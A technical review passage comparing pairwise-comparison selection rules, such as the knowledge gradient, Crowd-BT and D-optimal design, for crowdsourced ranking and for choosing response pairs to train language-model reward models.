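Chen and colleagues first simulated workers who were all fully reliable. They ran 100 trials with 10 items and 100 labels, and another 100 trials with 100 items and 1,000 labels. They drew the true scores from the same uniform distribution they gave AKG as its prior and generated the answers from the Bradley-Terry model, so all of AKG's assumptions held.

AKG had the highest average accuracy. With 10 items, it passed 70% after 20 labels, ordering about 32 of the 45 pairs correctly. Random choice did about as well at first but fell behind later. This fits the three-item example, in which every pair starts out equally useful. A selection rule needs some labels to identify which pairs are still in doubt.

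The random method updated its beliefs and sorted the items in the same way as AKG, so the difference in their results comes from the choice of pairs. Rank centrality, a different ranking algorithm, also did much better with AKG's pairs than with random ones. The labels collected for AKG's pairs could therefore be useful to a team that later changes how it estimates scores.

AKG also beat a rule that always picks the two items with the closest parameters, although AKG too spent much of its budget on close pairs, choosing some neighbouring pairs ten times as often as distant ones. Chen and colleagues could compute the best possible policy only for lists of up to four items, so how close AKG comes to it is unknown.

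Speed was one of the main reasons for the approximation. The table gives the time to choose one comparison. Adaptive polling is an older rule that picks the pair expected to change the posterior most.

| Items | AKG, all workers alike | AKG, also choosing among workers | Adaptive polling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.023 seconds | 0.038 seconds (10 workers) | 20 seconds |
| 25 | 0.75 seconds | 0.82 seconds (20 workers) | 42 minutes |
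| 100 | 22 seconds | 41 seconds (50 workers) | not run |

Choosing 1,000 comparisons one after another, at 22 seconds each, takes about six hours. Faster computers would help, but the computing time rises steeply with the number of items. Chen and colleagues warn that workers may leave if they have to wait, and suggest sending out several of the highest-scoring pairs at once. Such a batch could contain pairs that would provide much the same information, and they don't report testing this approach.

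They then simulated workers of varying reliability, with 10 workers for 10 items and 50 workers for 100 items. They mainly compared their method with Crowd-BT, a 2013 method by Xi Chen, Paul Bennett and colleagues that introduced the model of worker reliability they used. Crowd-BT chooses the item pair and worker expected to yield the most information about the scores and the worker's reliability, with a setting that balances the two. It does not explicitly measure how good the final ranking will be.

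AKG did best here too. Its lead was clearest at low budgets, although random choice again did about as well at the start. With 100 items, Crowd-BT did worse than even random choice. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of balancing learning about workers against learning about items when the crowd is large and mixed, a problem already noted in the Crowd-BT paper. They ran Crowd-BT with its balance setting fixed at 1, so another value might have done better.

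In a further simulation with 15 workers whose reliability ranged from 0.4 to 1, AKG gave more comparisons to the more reliable workers. AKG was also nearly as accurate with a moderately wrong prior on worker reliability as with the correct one. Chen and colleagues tested this by drawing the true reliabilities from three other distributions, with averages between about 67% and 91%, while AKG kept its usual prior with an average of 80%. None of these crowds was mostly unreliable, the case in which the prior could reverse the ranking.

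### Replaying real judgements

The test on real data used 491 paragraphs, each with a known reading difficulty from 1 to 12. On the platform CrowdFlower, 217 workers in the United States and Canada had judged which of two paragraphs was harder to read. Each worker compared at most 40 pairs, and their 7,898 comparisons covered at most 6.6% of the 120,295 possible pairs.

Chen and colleagues replayed these judgements by looking up the worker's recorded answer whenever AKG chose a pair and a worker. Most combinations had no recorded answer, so AKG could choose only from those that did. AKG was more accurate than random choice, Crowd-BT and rank centrality, especially at low budgets. It was more accurate whether the method assumed all workers were equally reliable or estimated each one's reliability.

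This replay is the best evidence that the rule works with human judgements, which needn't follow the Bradley-Terry model. But the workers answered questions that someone else had chosen, and a live system that kept showing them close pairs might have tired them or changed how they judged. Using only recorded answers was also bound to narrow the differences between methods somewhat, since any two methods that used the whole set would have exactly the same labels. Crowd-BT and rank centrality eventually reached a similar accuracy to AKG.

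The accuracy measure was also somewhat generous, because it counted either order as correct when two paragraphs had the same difficulty level. Even a random ranking would have scored above 50%, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with those from the simulations, though this doesn't favour one method over another.

### Finding only the best items

If a team needs only the best item or the best few, the comparisons inform a narrower decision, and the knowledge gradient runs out of useful ones sooner.

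Priekule and Meisel (2017), in *A Bayesian Ranking and Selection Problem with Pairwise Comparisons*, tested knowledge-gradient selection on lists of 5, 10 and 20 simulated items. They gave each pair its own unknown win probability and defined the best item as the one with the highest average chance of beating the others. Because the probabilities weren't based on common scores, a win for A over B gave no information about how A would do against C. The value of every comparison soon fell to zero, and their version of the rule then picked pairs at random.

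KG(*), the variant that considers several labels for the same pair together, did best. With 20 items and only 19 comparisons, its choice of best item improved by almost two places on average. The ordinary knowledge gradient came second and random choice third. Both knowledge-gradient rules also beat a knockout tournament with the same number of comparisons, but they had an advantage because they started with fairly accurate estimates of the win probabilities. With 5 or 10 items, those estimates alone identified a better item than the tournament did.

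In *Top-κ selection with pairwise comparisons*, Groves and Branke (2019) compared two methods for finding the best k items: a pairwise knowledge gradient and Pairwise Optimal Computing Budget Allocation (POCBAm), a rule adapted from simulation research. The knowledge gradient selects a comparison likely to change which items are in the top k. POCBAm selects the one expected to add most to the confidence that the current top k is right. Confidence can rise even when the selection stays the same, so POCBAm can still rank comparisons after the knowledge gradient no longer can.

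Both the knowledge gradient and POCBAm find the right items in the long run if a comparison can give an arbitrarily large numerical result, such as the money won in a poker game. If results are bounded, as wins and losses are, the knowledge gradient may stop selecting comparisons altogether. Groves and Branke (2020), in *Exploiting Transitivity for Top-k Selection with Score-Based Dueling Bandits*, report that POCBAm beat two established methods that drop items once their place is clear. They based their later work on POCBAm rather than the knowledge gradient.

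A later article, *Knowledge Gradient Procedure to Select the Best System Under Pairwise Comparisons*, assumes that each comparison gives a number with normally distributed noise. Under this assumption, the knowledge gradient has an exact formula and performs competitively with other leading methods. The assumption suits sports scores better than a labeller's choice between two answers.

### Three newer rules and a simple rival

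The newest tests come from school assessment, where teachers compare pairs of essays because they find this easier than giving consistent marks. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, compared six selection rules on simulated items. Three were new versions of the knowledge gradient, each with a different measure of what a label is worth:

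- **KG-Tau** picks the comparison expected to change the current ranking most.
- **KG-Entropy** picks the one expected to remove most uncertainty about the items' positions.
- **KG-SSR** picks the one expected to do most to separate the items. It measures separation by comparing the spread of the estimated scores with the remaining uncertainty about each.

The other three were random choice, a rule that avoids repeating pairs, and plain entropy, which picks the pair whose predicted order is most uncertain. Plain entropy needs no look-ahead. Unlike the entropy-based rule that estimates how much a label would reduce uncertainty about the scores, it doesn't account for noise in the answer.

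Jayasinghe and colleagues used 5 to 25 items, with 5 to 30 comparisons per item, and ran each setting 50 times. The items' true abilities had a spread of 15, and the noise in each item's performance ranged from almost nothing to 10. They tested all six rules on the same simulated problems, so they could detect fairly small differences between the rules.

Plain entropy gave the most accurate rankings at every noise level up to 5, the level the researchers considered closest to real assessment. At that level, KG-SSR was a close second and KG-Tau was third, while KG-Entropy was the worst of the six methods, behind random choice. At a noise level of 10, KG-SSR overtook plain entropy.

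The two leading methods, plain entropy and KG-SSR, differed little in accuracy. With 10 items and 100 comparisons, both typically put 2 of the 45 pairs in the wrong order at noise level 5. At level 10, plain entropy typically got 4 pairs wrong and KG-SSR got 3. However, plain entropy was better at estimating how likely each item was to hold each position at level 10, which matters if the team wants to know how far to trust the ranking.

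Jayasinghe and colleagues suggest that when judgements are unreliable, plain entropy selects pairs because of noise, whereas KG-SSR concentrates on differences that labels can establish. Another of their experiments casts some doubt on this, because KG-SSR lost its advantage when they added a different kind of noise by replacing some of the answers with coin tosses. At noise level 10, plain entropy could tolerate 20% coin tosses while keeping errors to 10% of pairs, but KG-SSR could tolerate none.

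Some preference tasks may be noisier than anything in this simulation. If abilities are normally distributed with a spread of 15, two judges would agree on about 74% of randomly chosen pairs at the highest noise level, 10, and 86% at level 5. In the test by Banerjee and colleagues, two people agreed on only 60% of summary comparisons. How the rules would rank at that much noise is untested.

None of the three new rules has AKG's objective, so these results don't necessarily contradict the 2016 tests, in which AKG beat the rule that picks the closest items. AKG maximizes the expected accuracy of the ranking, while KG-Tau maximizes the expected amount of change, and a label can rearrange a ranking without making it much more reliable. Jayasinghe and colleagues didn't include AKG, so nobody has tested it directly against plain entropy under their conditions. The choice of objective matters,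 since rules that all look one label ahead finished anywhere from second place to last place.

### Pairs that the rules never try

A rule that always picks the highest-scoring pair can ignore some pairs indefinitely. Jayasinghe and colleagues measured this with 15 items (105 pairs) and 450 comparisons at noise level 5.

| Rule | Share of pairs compared at least once | Share when 20% of choices are random |
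|---|---|---|
| Plain entropy | 49% | 72% |
| KG-SSR | 66% | 81% |
| KG-Tau | 99% | |
| KG-Entropy | 99% | |

The figures matter because the same paper proves that the model's beliefs settle on the true scores, and so on the true ranking, even when earlier answers influence which pair comes next. The proof requires every pair to keep receiving at least some fixed share of the comparisons, however small. To guarantee this, the paper adds forced exploration, in which the system picks a pair at random with probability ε and otherwise follows the rule. It tests values of ε up to 20%.

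Plain entropy and KG-SSR have no such guarantee without forced exploration. Jayasinghe and colleagues think KG-Tau and KG-Entropy meet the condition without it because they reached 99% of the pairs. But the condition concerns how often each pair recurs in the long run, and reaching a pair once in 450 comparisons doesn't establish that.

All the rules converged towards the true ranking without forced exploration, even though some pairs were never judged. Their final accuracy was the same as with forced exploration or slightly better. Because score gaps add up, comparisons that link the whole list can determine the order of the unjudged pairs. The proof's condition guarantees convergence but is stricter than necessary.

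KG-Entropy tried almost every pair, while plain entropy tried half of them. This also casts doubt on the researchers' suggestion that KG-Entropy did poorly because it exploits its information too narrowly, while plain entropy explores more effectively. More likely, KG-Entropy did poorly because it spread its comparisons too thinly and used many on pairs whose order was already clear.

Labelling every pair is realistic only for short lists. A list of 100 items has 4,950 pairs, so the 1,000 labels in the larger 2016 simulation could have covered at most about a fifth of them under any selection rule.

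## How would the rule be written for a reward model?

A crowdsourced ranking only has to order the listed items, but a reward model has to score responses that no labeller has seen, to prompts that users haven't sent yet. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) uses ranking methods to choose pairs and acknowledges that this difference limits those methods. Training also has to generalise from the annotated pairs to every token a language model writes.

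Most responses also have no comparisons of their own. In the pool of 1,000 prompts, one label per prompt would leave 28,000 of the 30,000 responses unjudged. AKG would leave all of those tied because it gives every item its own parameter.

Labellers normally compare two responses to the same prompt, so no label links two prompts directly. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, also tried comparisons across prompts and found that they made labelling more efficient, though a labeller may struggle to judge whether a good recipe is better than a good poem. When both responses answer the same prompt, most of a label's value has to come through features they share with responses to other prompts, because the labelled prompt may never come up again.

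### What the team wants from better scores

Kendall's tau gives as much credit for ordering the two worst items correctly as for ordering the two best. Its nearest equivalent for a reward model is held-out preference accuracy, the share of fresh labels that the model predicts correctly. A team can measure this cheaply, before it trains any language model. But this measure also counts all mistakes equally, whether they involve the best responses or the worst, and it depends on which pairs are in the held-out set.

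Best-of-n sampling suggests the narrower goal of maximizing the expected true score of the response that the reward model ranks first. Confusing eighth place with ninth then has no effect, but ranking the wrong response first loses the full difference between its true score and that of the best response.

A team that trains a language model on the scores cares about the reward of the resulting policy (the probability that the model gives each response). Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) choose pairs for DPO with this goal in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* In one simulation with known rewards, their policy's shortfall from the best possible policy was 4% to 44% smaller than with a design aimed at accurate rankings. The simulated judgements followed the model that their method assumes, but this was true for both designs, so the result suggests that the choice of goal matters.

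### What one label does to the weights

No published paper appears to give the knowledge gradient for choosing response pairs to train a reward model. The version below is derived from Wu and Gardner's Gaussian-process formula. That formula applies because a score that is a weighted sum of fixed features, with normally distributed weights, is a Gaussian process.

Write the score as s = η·φ, as before, and let the posterior for the weights η be normal with mean m and covariance matrix S. For a pair A and B, let z = φ_A − φ_B be the difference between their features. The score gap then has mean m·z and variance v = zᵀSz. With probit noise of variance 1, A wins with probability Φ(τ), where

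τ = m·z / √(v + 1)

The two possible labels move the mean of the weights to

- if A wins: m⁺ = m + (d(τ)/Φ(τ)) · Sz/√(v + 1)
- if B wins: m⁻ = m − (d(τ)/Φ(−τ)) · Sz/√(v + 1)

Both moves are along the vector Sz, in opposite directions. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decision Making for Expensive Cost Functions* (Wang, Wang and Powell, 2017) gives the same update for predicting success or failure from features. The label changes the expected score of any response with features φ in proportion to φ·Sz, even if that response answers a different prompt. If A and B have nearly identical features, z is close to zero and the label changes almost nothing.

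Now let V_p(m) be the value of the best decision at prompt p when the weights have mean m, and let ω_p be the share of future use that prompt p represents. The knowledge gradient is

KG(A, B) = Σ_p ω_p · [Φ(τ)·V_p(m⁺) + Φ(−τ)·V_p(m⁻) − V_p(m)]

For best-of-n sampling, V_p is the highest expected score among the n responses to prompt p. For held-out accuracy, V_p is the probability that the model's predicted winner matches a new label. That probability also depends on the covariance after the label, so the calculation has to update S as well as m.

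The sum over prompts gives more value to a label that affects more of the target prompts. For example, suppose one candidate pair differs only in whether the answer includes a safety warning, and another only in whether a poem rhymes. The reward model's weights on these two features are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A label on either pair moves its weight up or down by 0.56. The team has 1,000 target prompts with two responses each, which differ only in the warning for 900 prompts and only in the rhyme for the other 100. Knowing which way a weight moved gains the team 0.28 over choosing blindly on each prompt that weight affects. The warning label is worth 254 in total and the rhyme label 28.

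An entropy-based rule that measures uncertainty about the weights would treat these pairs as equal, and so would EUBO. The general principle behind EUBO comes from an earlier paper, *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010). It proved that, when a user is asked to pick a favourite from a set of products, the best set to ask about is also the best set to recommend, meaning the one from which the user's pick has the highest expected value. This works for a shop because its questions and recommendations draw on the same products. A reward-model team asks a labeller about two existing responses in order to choose a different response for someone else, so the principle no longer applies.

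A closer parallel is the medical method in *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026). Clinicians compare pairs of outcomes, and the method picks the comparison expected to reveal most about the share of patients for whom treatment is preferable. That share determines the treatment policy, and the method aims for accuracy over the population that doctors will treat. It still chooses comparisons for the information they provide rather than for the gain from a better decision.

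Targeting requires the team to say in advance which prompts matter. If users later ask about something else, the labels chosen for those prompts may be the wrong ones. Shen and colleagues prefer a rule that reduces uncertainty about all the weights together, partly because it doesn't require choosing prompts in advance.

### Why a penalised policy can use almost any label

Let π be the policy and π₀ the reference policy, the starting model that a penalty keeps it close to. For one prompt, the objective is

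J(π) = Σ_y π(y)·r(y) − β·KL(π, π₀)

Here r(y) is the reward of response y, KL is a standard measure of how far π has moved from π₀, and β is the weight of the penalty. Han and colleagues restate the known solution, in which the best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and divides by the total:

π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

Rearranging this gives r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β·log Z. The average of the first term over π* is β·KL(π*, π₀), which the penalty cancels, so the value of the best policy is β·log Z.

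When the rewards are uncertain, the team can replace each one by its posterior mean, because J is linear in the rewards for any fixed policy. The decision value at prompt p becomes

V_p(m) = β · log Σ_y π₀(y)·exp(m·φ_y/β)

This function is called a log-sum-exp. It curves upward wherever the relative scores change, whereas the highest score bends only where a different response becomes the highest. The expected scores after the label, averaged over the two possible labels, equal their present values, and the average height of an upward-curving function at two points is greater than its height at their average. So any label that changes the relative scores of responses the reference policy can produce has positive value. A label that raised every score for a prompt equally would have no value, because the policy wouldn't change.

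The table reuses the close pair and the lopsided pair, each with score variances of 1. The reference policy gives both responses equal probability, and the penalty weight is 1.

| Goal | Gain from a label, means 0.2 and 0 | Gain from a label, means 3 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next label on the pair | 19 percentage points | 0 |
| Return the better response | 0.37 | 0 |
| Train the penalised policy | 0.10 | 0.013 |

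For the lopsided pair, the best policy gives A with probability 95% before the label. A win for A raises this to 96%, and a win for B lowers it to 63%. The team's favourite is A in both cases, but the label still improves the policy by adjusting how often it gives A. For the close pair, the penalised policy gains less than a free choice would, because the penalty keeps it from giving the same response every time.

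With a penalty weight of 0.1, the log-sum-exp behaves almost like a plain maximum. The close pair is worth 0.35, while the lopsided pair is worth 0.00002, which is positive but negligible. With a penalty weight of 10, the pairs are worth 0.011 and 0.003, and the value of a label is nearly proportional to how much it reduces the variance of the score gap. The penalty weight therefore determines whether the rule favours pairs whose labels could change the winner or pairs whose labels simply reduce uncertainty.

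Summing over many prompts also helps under the best-of-n goal. A label on the lopsided pair can't change the choice between those two responses, but it may change which of two closely matched responses ranks first for another prompt. With thousands of target prompts, a knowledge gradient of exactly zero should be rare, provided the responses share features.

The formula also assumes that training reaches the best policy for the given scores. Real training may stop short of that policy, and may also find responses outside the sample used to estimate the sum.

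### Computing it for a large pool

The matrix S is manageable if only the final layer of the reward model is treated as uncertain. Liu and colleagues list the number of features that various language models supply to that layer: 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3. At 4,096 features, S has 16.8 million entries and takes up about 67 megabytes. A covariance matrix for all seven billion parameters would be infeasible.

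If the pool of 30,000 responses is also the target set, the rule requires 30,000 new scores for each of two labels on each of 435,000 pairs, or 26 billion in all. Each score needs only an addition and a multiplication if the computer first stores the covariance between every two responses, which takes about 3.6 gigabytes. A single graphics processor can handle this. For a larger pool, the team can estimate the sum from a random sample of target prompts.

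For the penalised policy, a second-order approximation removes the sum over responses:

KG ≈ (1/2β) · d(τ)²/(Φ(τ)·Φ(−τ)) · zᵀSCSz/(v + 1)

The matrix C records how much each combination of features varies among the responses that the current best policy would give, averaged over the target prompts. C is computed once and reused for every pair. A pair scores highly if its label is hard to predict and would reduce uncertainty about feature combinations that matter to the policy. In the two-response example, the approximation correctly gives 0.10 for the close pair, but it gives 0.006 for the lopsided pair, where the correct value is 0.013. The second value is wrong because a surprise win for B moves the lopsided pair's gap from 3 to 0.5, which is too large a change for a local approximation.

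Han and colleagues arrive at a similar quantity by a different route. They prove upper and lower bounds on how far a DPO-trained policy falls short of the best one after n labels. Both bounds are proportional to

tr(I·Σ⁺)/n

where I measures how strongly each combination of parameters affects the policy's choices, Σ measures how well the selected pairs cover those combinations, Σ⁺ is a generalized inverse of Σ, and tr adds up the diagonal entries. Poor coverage of something the policy depends on makes the quantity large.

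Their method chooses the whole set of pairs before any labels arrive, so it isn't a knowledge gradient. They evaluate the formula at the reference policy and prove that this is nearly optimal if the best policy is close to the reference. The matrix Σ also doesn't account for how predictable each label is, so a pair with a clear favourite counts as much as a close one with the same features. The bounds account for this difference through their constants. The knowledge gradient includes it directly, but only as accurately as the current model can predict labels.

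### Where the covariance comes from

For the logistic curve that most reward models use, Shen and colleagues build the covariance from the labels collected so far:

S = (I/σ² + Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i)·z_i·z_iᵀ)⁻¹

In this formula, I is the identity matrix, σ² is the variance of each weight before labelling, and p_i is the predicted chance that the first response wins comparison i. The formula is a Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the most probable weights. A comparison contributes most when its responses differ greatly and its outcome is hard to predict.

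The team has to rescale the scores to combine this covariance with the probit update. Wang, Wang and Powell (2015), in *The Knowledge Gradient with Logistic Belief Models for Binary Classification*, keep the logistic curve and approximate the average chance of a win by evaluating it at a gap of m·z/√(1 + πv/8). That formula is correct, but both of their papers print the scaling between the logistic and probit curves as π/8 when it should be √(π/8), about 0.63.

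With 2,500 labels, at least 1,596 independent combinations of the 4,096 weights have no data, so their uncertainty comes from the assumed σ². If σ² is too large, the rule will favour pairs that differ in unusual ways, whether or not those differences affect anyone's judgement.

The features aren't fixed either, because engineers usually train the whole network, and each retraining changes what the 4,096 numbers represent. The old S then describes weights on features that no longer exist, so the team has to recompute it from all the labels after each round. Even then, the derivation leaves out any benefit a label has through improving the features.

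*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) models uncertainty throughout the network without an enormous matrix. The method trains the network on an initial set of labels, records the parameters as training proceeds, and finds the few directions that account for most of their movement. It then keeps a normal posterior over positions along those directions and updates it after every label. The knowledge gradient could use this posterior, although the score is no longer a weighted sum of fixed features. The posterior will treat anything that didn't vary during the initial training as certain.

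An ensemble of K separately trained reward models provides another posterior, in which each member is one possible set of scores. If member k gives A a chance p_k of winning, then after a win for A the expected score of any response i becomes

(p_1·s_1i + … + p_K·s_Ki) / (p_1 + … + p_K)

where s_ki is member k's score for that response. For a win by B, 1 − p_k replaces p_k. The members' scores need a common baseline within each prompt, since comparisons never fix one. The calculation needs no matrix and works for any network, but it can only redistribute belief among the K members. After a few surprising labels one member may hold nearly all the weight, and the ensemble needs retraining.

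Such approximations can still help. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) studies university course allocation and chooses comparisons to improve the bundle each student receives. It reports that networks representing reducible uncertainty, combined with a suitable selection rule, doubled performance compared with every alternative tested. Language models answered the comparisons for the students, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform with noisy human labellers.

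### Filling a batch

A team that sends labellers hundreds of pairs at once can't simply take the highest-scoring ones. Suppose the pool contains two pairs in which the responses differ only in a safety warning. Each is worth 254 alone, and the rhyme pair is worth 28. If the two warning labels agree, the team makes the same choice it would have made after the first, and if they disagree, they cancel out and the team keeps its original choice. Under the best-of-n goal, the second warning label therefore adds nothing, and a batch of two should contain one warning pair and the rhyme pair, for a total of 282.

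However, the right batch depends on the goal. For a policy with a penalty weight of 1, the first warning label is worth 35, the second adds 17, and the rhyme label is worth only 4. The two warning labels are then the better choice, even though they are near-duplicates, because the policy benefits from greater confidence.

An exact calculation has to consider every combination of labels, and a batch of 20 pairs has 1,048,576. The natural shortcut is to add one pair at a time, each time choosing the pair that adds most to those already in the batch. The safer way to value each candidate is to simulate many possible sets of labels for the pairs already chosen, update both m and S for each set, and average the candidate's knowledge gradient over the sets. Shrinking S alone after each addition, as though a label had arrived, isn't enough because the labels will also move m. In the warning example,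 that would value the second warning label at 189 instead of zero, and the rule would still pass over the rhyme pair.

Shen and colleagues instead score a whole batch by the determinant of its information matrix, which is large only if the pairs cover many different directions. Suppose two features each have prior variance 1, and each label adds 4 units of information about one of them. Including the prior, two labels on the same feature give a determinant of 9 × 1 = 9, and one label on each gives 5 × 5 = 25.

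Searching every possible batch is impractical, so Shen and colleagues approximate the determinant by scoring each pair separately and taking the pairs with the highest scores. This weakens the protection against duplicates, because two identical pairs get the same score and the batch may well include both. They also suggest drawing pairs at random in proportion to their scores, which would spread the batch out somewhat.

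Viappiani and Boutilier showed that adding one option at a time works well for a different problem, choosing which products to include in a single question. According to *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022), which uses their result, this method is guaranteed to find a set with at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value when answers are free of error, and noisy answers lower the value by a bounded amount. The proof requires each addition to be worth less as the set grows. Batches of questions can violate this because two labels can be valuable together when neither is alone, as *Active Collaborative Filtering* (2012) also notes.

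### Value for money

If some pairs cost more to label than others, the simplest adjustment is to divide each knowledge gradient by the cost of the label. Costs can vary widely, since annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair. If a 10-second pair has a knowledge gradient of 0.03 and a 5-minute pair has one of 0.10, the quick pair gives 0.18 per minute of labelling and the slow one 0.02. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) lists as a limitation that it assigned every pair the same cost, although some are harder to judge. A team could use its earlier labels to predict labelling time from the length and subject of the responses.

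The same value can help the team decide when to stop labelling. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) suggests using the value of information this way to end a series of questions. The team would have to put a price on a unit of reward, which it doesn't need to do when ranking pairs by value per dollar. The test can also stop labelling too early if the value of labels follows an S-curve.

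The team may also be able to buy a different kind of judgement. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) divide a budget between true labels and preferences to estimate a property of the whole population as precisely as possible. In their setting, two AI models each guess a numerical answer for free. A person can say which guess is closer for a price of 1, or supply the true answer for a higher price ρ.

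They prove that the best budget includes preferences if

ρ > (e₁ − e₃)/(e₂ − e₃)

The numerator is the information a true label adds to the free guesses, and the denominator is the information a preference adds. If a true label adds 10 units and a preference adds 2, preferences belong in the budget once a true label costs more than five times as much as a preference. The condition assumes that the split doesn't depend on the individual item and that the supporting statistical models are accurate.

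Dong and colleagues tested their method on 5,512 online requests to estimate how hedging words such as "maybe" relate to politeness. The method gave narrower confidence intervals than spending the whole budget on human politeness scores. However, they derived each preference from the human score by checking which AI guess was closer to it, so nobody compared the guesses directly and the preferences contained no errors beyond any in the scores.

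They also prove that some true labels are indispensable whenever true labels contain information that preferences lack. A reward-model team needn't worry about this, because it only needs relative scores and often has no true answer to buy. The closest equivalent to a true label would be a careful numerical grade for a single response. The team could compute the knowledge gradient of a grade and of a comparison, measuring both by the expected improvement in the same final decision, and divide each by its price.

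### The nearest tests

No published experiment appears to have tested the knowledge gradient on preferences between language-model responses. Wang and colleagues used similar mathematics, but to find the single option most likely to succeed, such as a medical treatment. They used small public datasets, on subjects such as blood transfusion and glass identification, and simulated the labels from a logistic model. They allowed each rule 30 measurements and averaged the results over 100 runs. The knowledge gradient needed no tuning and in most cases found better options than the other rules, especially early on. Those rules included random choice, picking the most uncertain option, and expected improvement.

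In the 2015 version, rules based on uncertainty or on information about the weights did well on some datasets and badly on others. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because those rules are designed to predict every label accurately, while the knowledge gradient is designed only to find the best option. They also extended the knowledge gradient to decisions that depend on a patient's characteristics, which correspond to a prompt, but didn't add up a label's value over many future patients.

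The rule provably finds the best option eventually. The proof relies on breaking near-ties at random, so once every option's value is close to zero, the rule chooses uniformly at random. This keeps the rule from labelling one item forever, but the proof doesn't show that the rule is efficient with a realistic budget.

The closest test of look-ahead selection on preferences is in a robotics paper, *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), which used simulated people and a Gaussian-process reward model. Its look-ahead rule needed about 413 comparisons to reduce prediction errors to 10%, compared with 563 for a rule based on information alone and 958 for random choice. The look-ahead rule includes the information measure in its score, so the 27% reduction from 563 suggests that looking ahead can improve on using information alone. The rule was designed to make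 predictions accurate, so the study doesn't test whether choosing pairs to improve the final policy produces a better policy.

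## Should labellers see close pairs or clearly unequal ones?

The answer depends mainly on what the team trains with the labels. For a reward model, the best results have come from pairs whose outcome is uncertain and whose responses differ in unfamiliar ways. For fine-tuning with DPO, the best results have come from pairs in which one response is much better, although the labels may contribute little of that benefit.

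Three recent papers seem to give incompatible advice. *Active Reward Modeling* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025), the conference version of *Reviving The Classics*, recommends pairs with "moderate reward differences". Zhao and Jun recommend near-ties, and Melikidze and colleagues recommend the pairs with the largest predicted gap in quality.

### Moderate gaps

Shen and colleagues score pairs by their Fisher information, a standard measure of how much an observation narrows down unknown parameters. For the weights in the reward model's final layer, it is the term that each label contributes in their covariance formula:

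p(1 − p) · z zᵀ

where p is again the predicted chance that A wins and z the difference in features. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the label. It equals 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. The matrix z zᵀ records which features differ and by how much.

A pair is informative only if its winner is uncertain and its two responses differ enough in their features. It is hard to predict which of two nearly identical drafts will win, but their features hardly differ. A superb answer and a page of gibberish differ in many features, but the winner is obvious. Shen and colleagues compare the second case to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner.

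Moderate gaps are the most informative if the responses differ in only one feature. The score gap g is then proportional to the feature difference, so the information is proportional to p(1 − p)·g². This is 0.20 at a gap of 1, peaks at 0.44 at a gap of 2.4, and falls to 0.28 at a gap of 4. The best pair in this case is therefore fairly unequal, with a 92% chance that the labeller prefers the higher-scoring response. But with thousands of features, two responses can differ greatly and still have equal scores, because their strengths and weaknesses cancel out. Such a pair has a large z and a 50% prediction, so it can be more informative than any pair with a moderate gap.

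Choosing a batch by the determinant of its total information is called D-optimal design. A "past-aware" version includes the information from earlier labels. Adding one pair then multiplies the determinant by

1 + p(1 − p)·v

where v is the posterior variance of the score gap, as before. This shows why unfamiliar features matter: v is large when earlier labels have revealed little about the features that separate the two responses.

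Shen and colleagues tested eight rules with responses from three language models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. At each step they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, which gave 22,500 possible pairs, and had between 125 and 1,000 of them labelled by an existing reward model instead of people. They then retrained their own reward model and measured how well it ranked 500 responses to each test prompt and how good its top choice was.

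Both versions of D-optimal design did best on both measures, and their results varied less between the five runs. They beat a rule that picks pairs with predictions closest to 50% and a rule that picks pairs with the largest predicted gaps, so neither extreme worked best for training a reward model. D-optimal design also did better with smaller batches and more frequent retraining.

The closest-to-50% rule improved most when the researchers allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts. A likely reason is that near-ties within a prompt are often between similar answers, while responses to different prompts can have equal scores yet differ in almost every feature.

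### Near-ties

Zhao and Jun set a different goal, which is to predict the winner of every pair in the pool correctly. They first work out how to divide the labels if the true gaps were known:

minimize over λ: the largest value, over all pairs, of √(zᵀH⁻¹z) / |gap|

Here λ gives each pair's share of the labels, and H is the average Fisher information under that allocation. The numerator measures the remaining uncertainty about a pair's gap. Because the gap is in the denominator, a pair with a gap of 0.1 needs an estimate ten times as precise as a pair with a gap of 1, and so roughly a hundred times as much information.

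Both methods use the same Fisher information. D-optimal design reduces uncertainty about all the weights together, while Zhao and Jun's design reduces it only as much as is needed to tell which response in each pair is better.

The true gaps are unknown in advance, so their algorithm works in rounds. It estimates the gaps, removes pairs that are clearly decided, and estimates the rest more precisely. They prove that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, it stops and predicts every winner correctly. Apart from logarithmic factors, the main term in the number of labels is proportional to the square of the minimized ratio. This term is at most 2.8 times the corresponding quantity in their lower bound on the number of labels needed if no gap is larger than 3, and at most 19 times if gaps reach 5.

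They also propose a simpler rule that always picks the pair with the highest value of

width of the uncertainty − |estimated gap|

This is how much the uncertainty about a gap must shrink before zero is no longer a plausible value. Suppose 100 pairs each depend on a separate feature, and 99 have a gap of 1 while one has a gap of 0.1. A rule based only on uncertainty spreads its labels almost evenly, so it needs a number proportional to 100/0.1², or 10,000. The simpler rule needs a number proportional to 100 + 1/0.1², or 200. If every gap were 0.1, this advantage would disappear.

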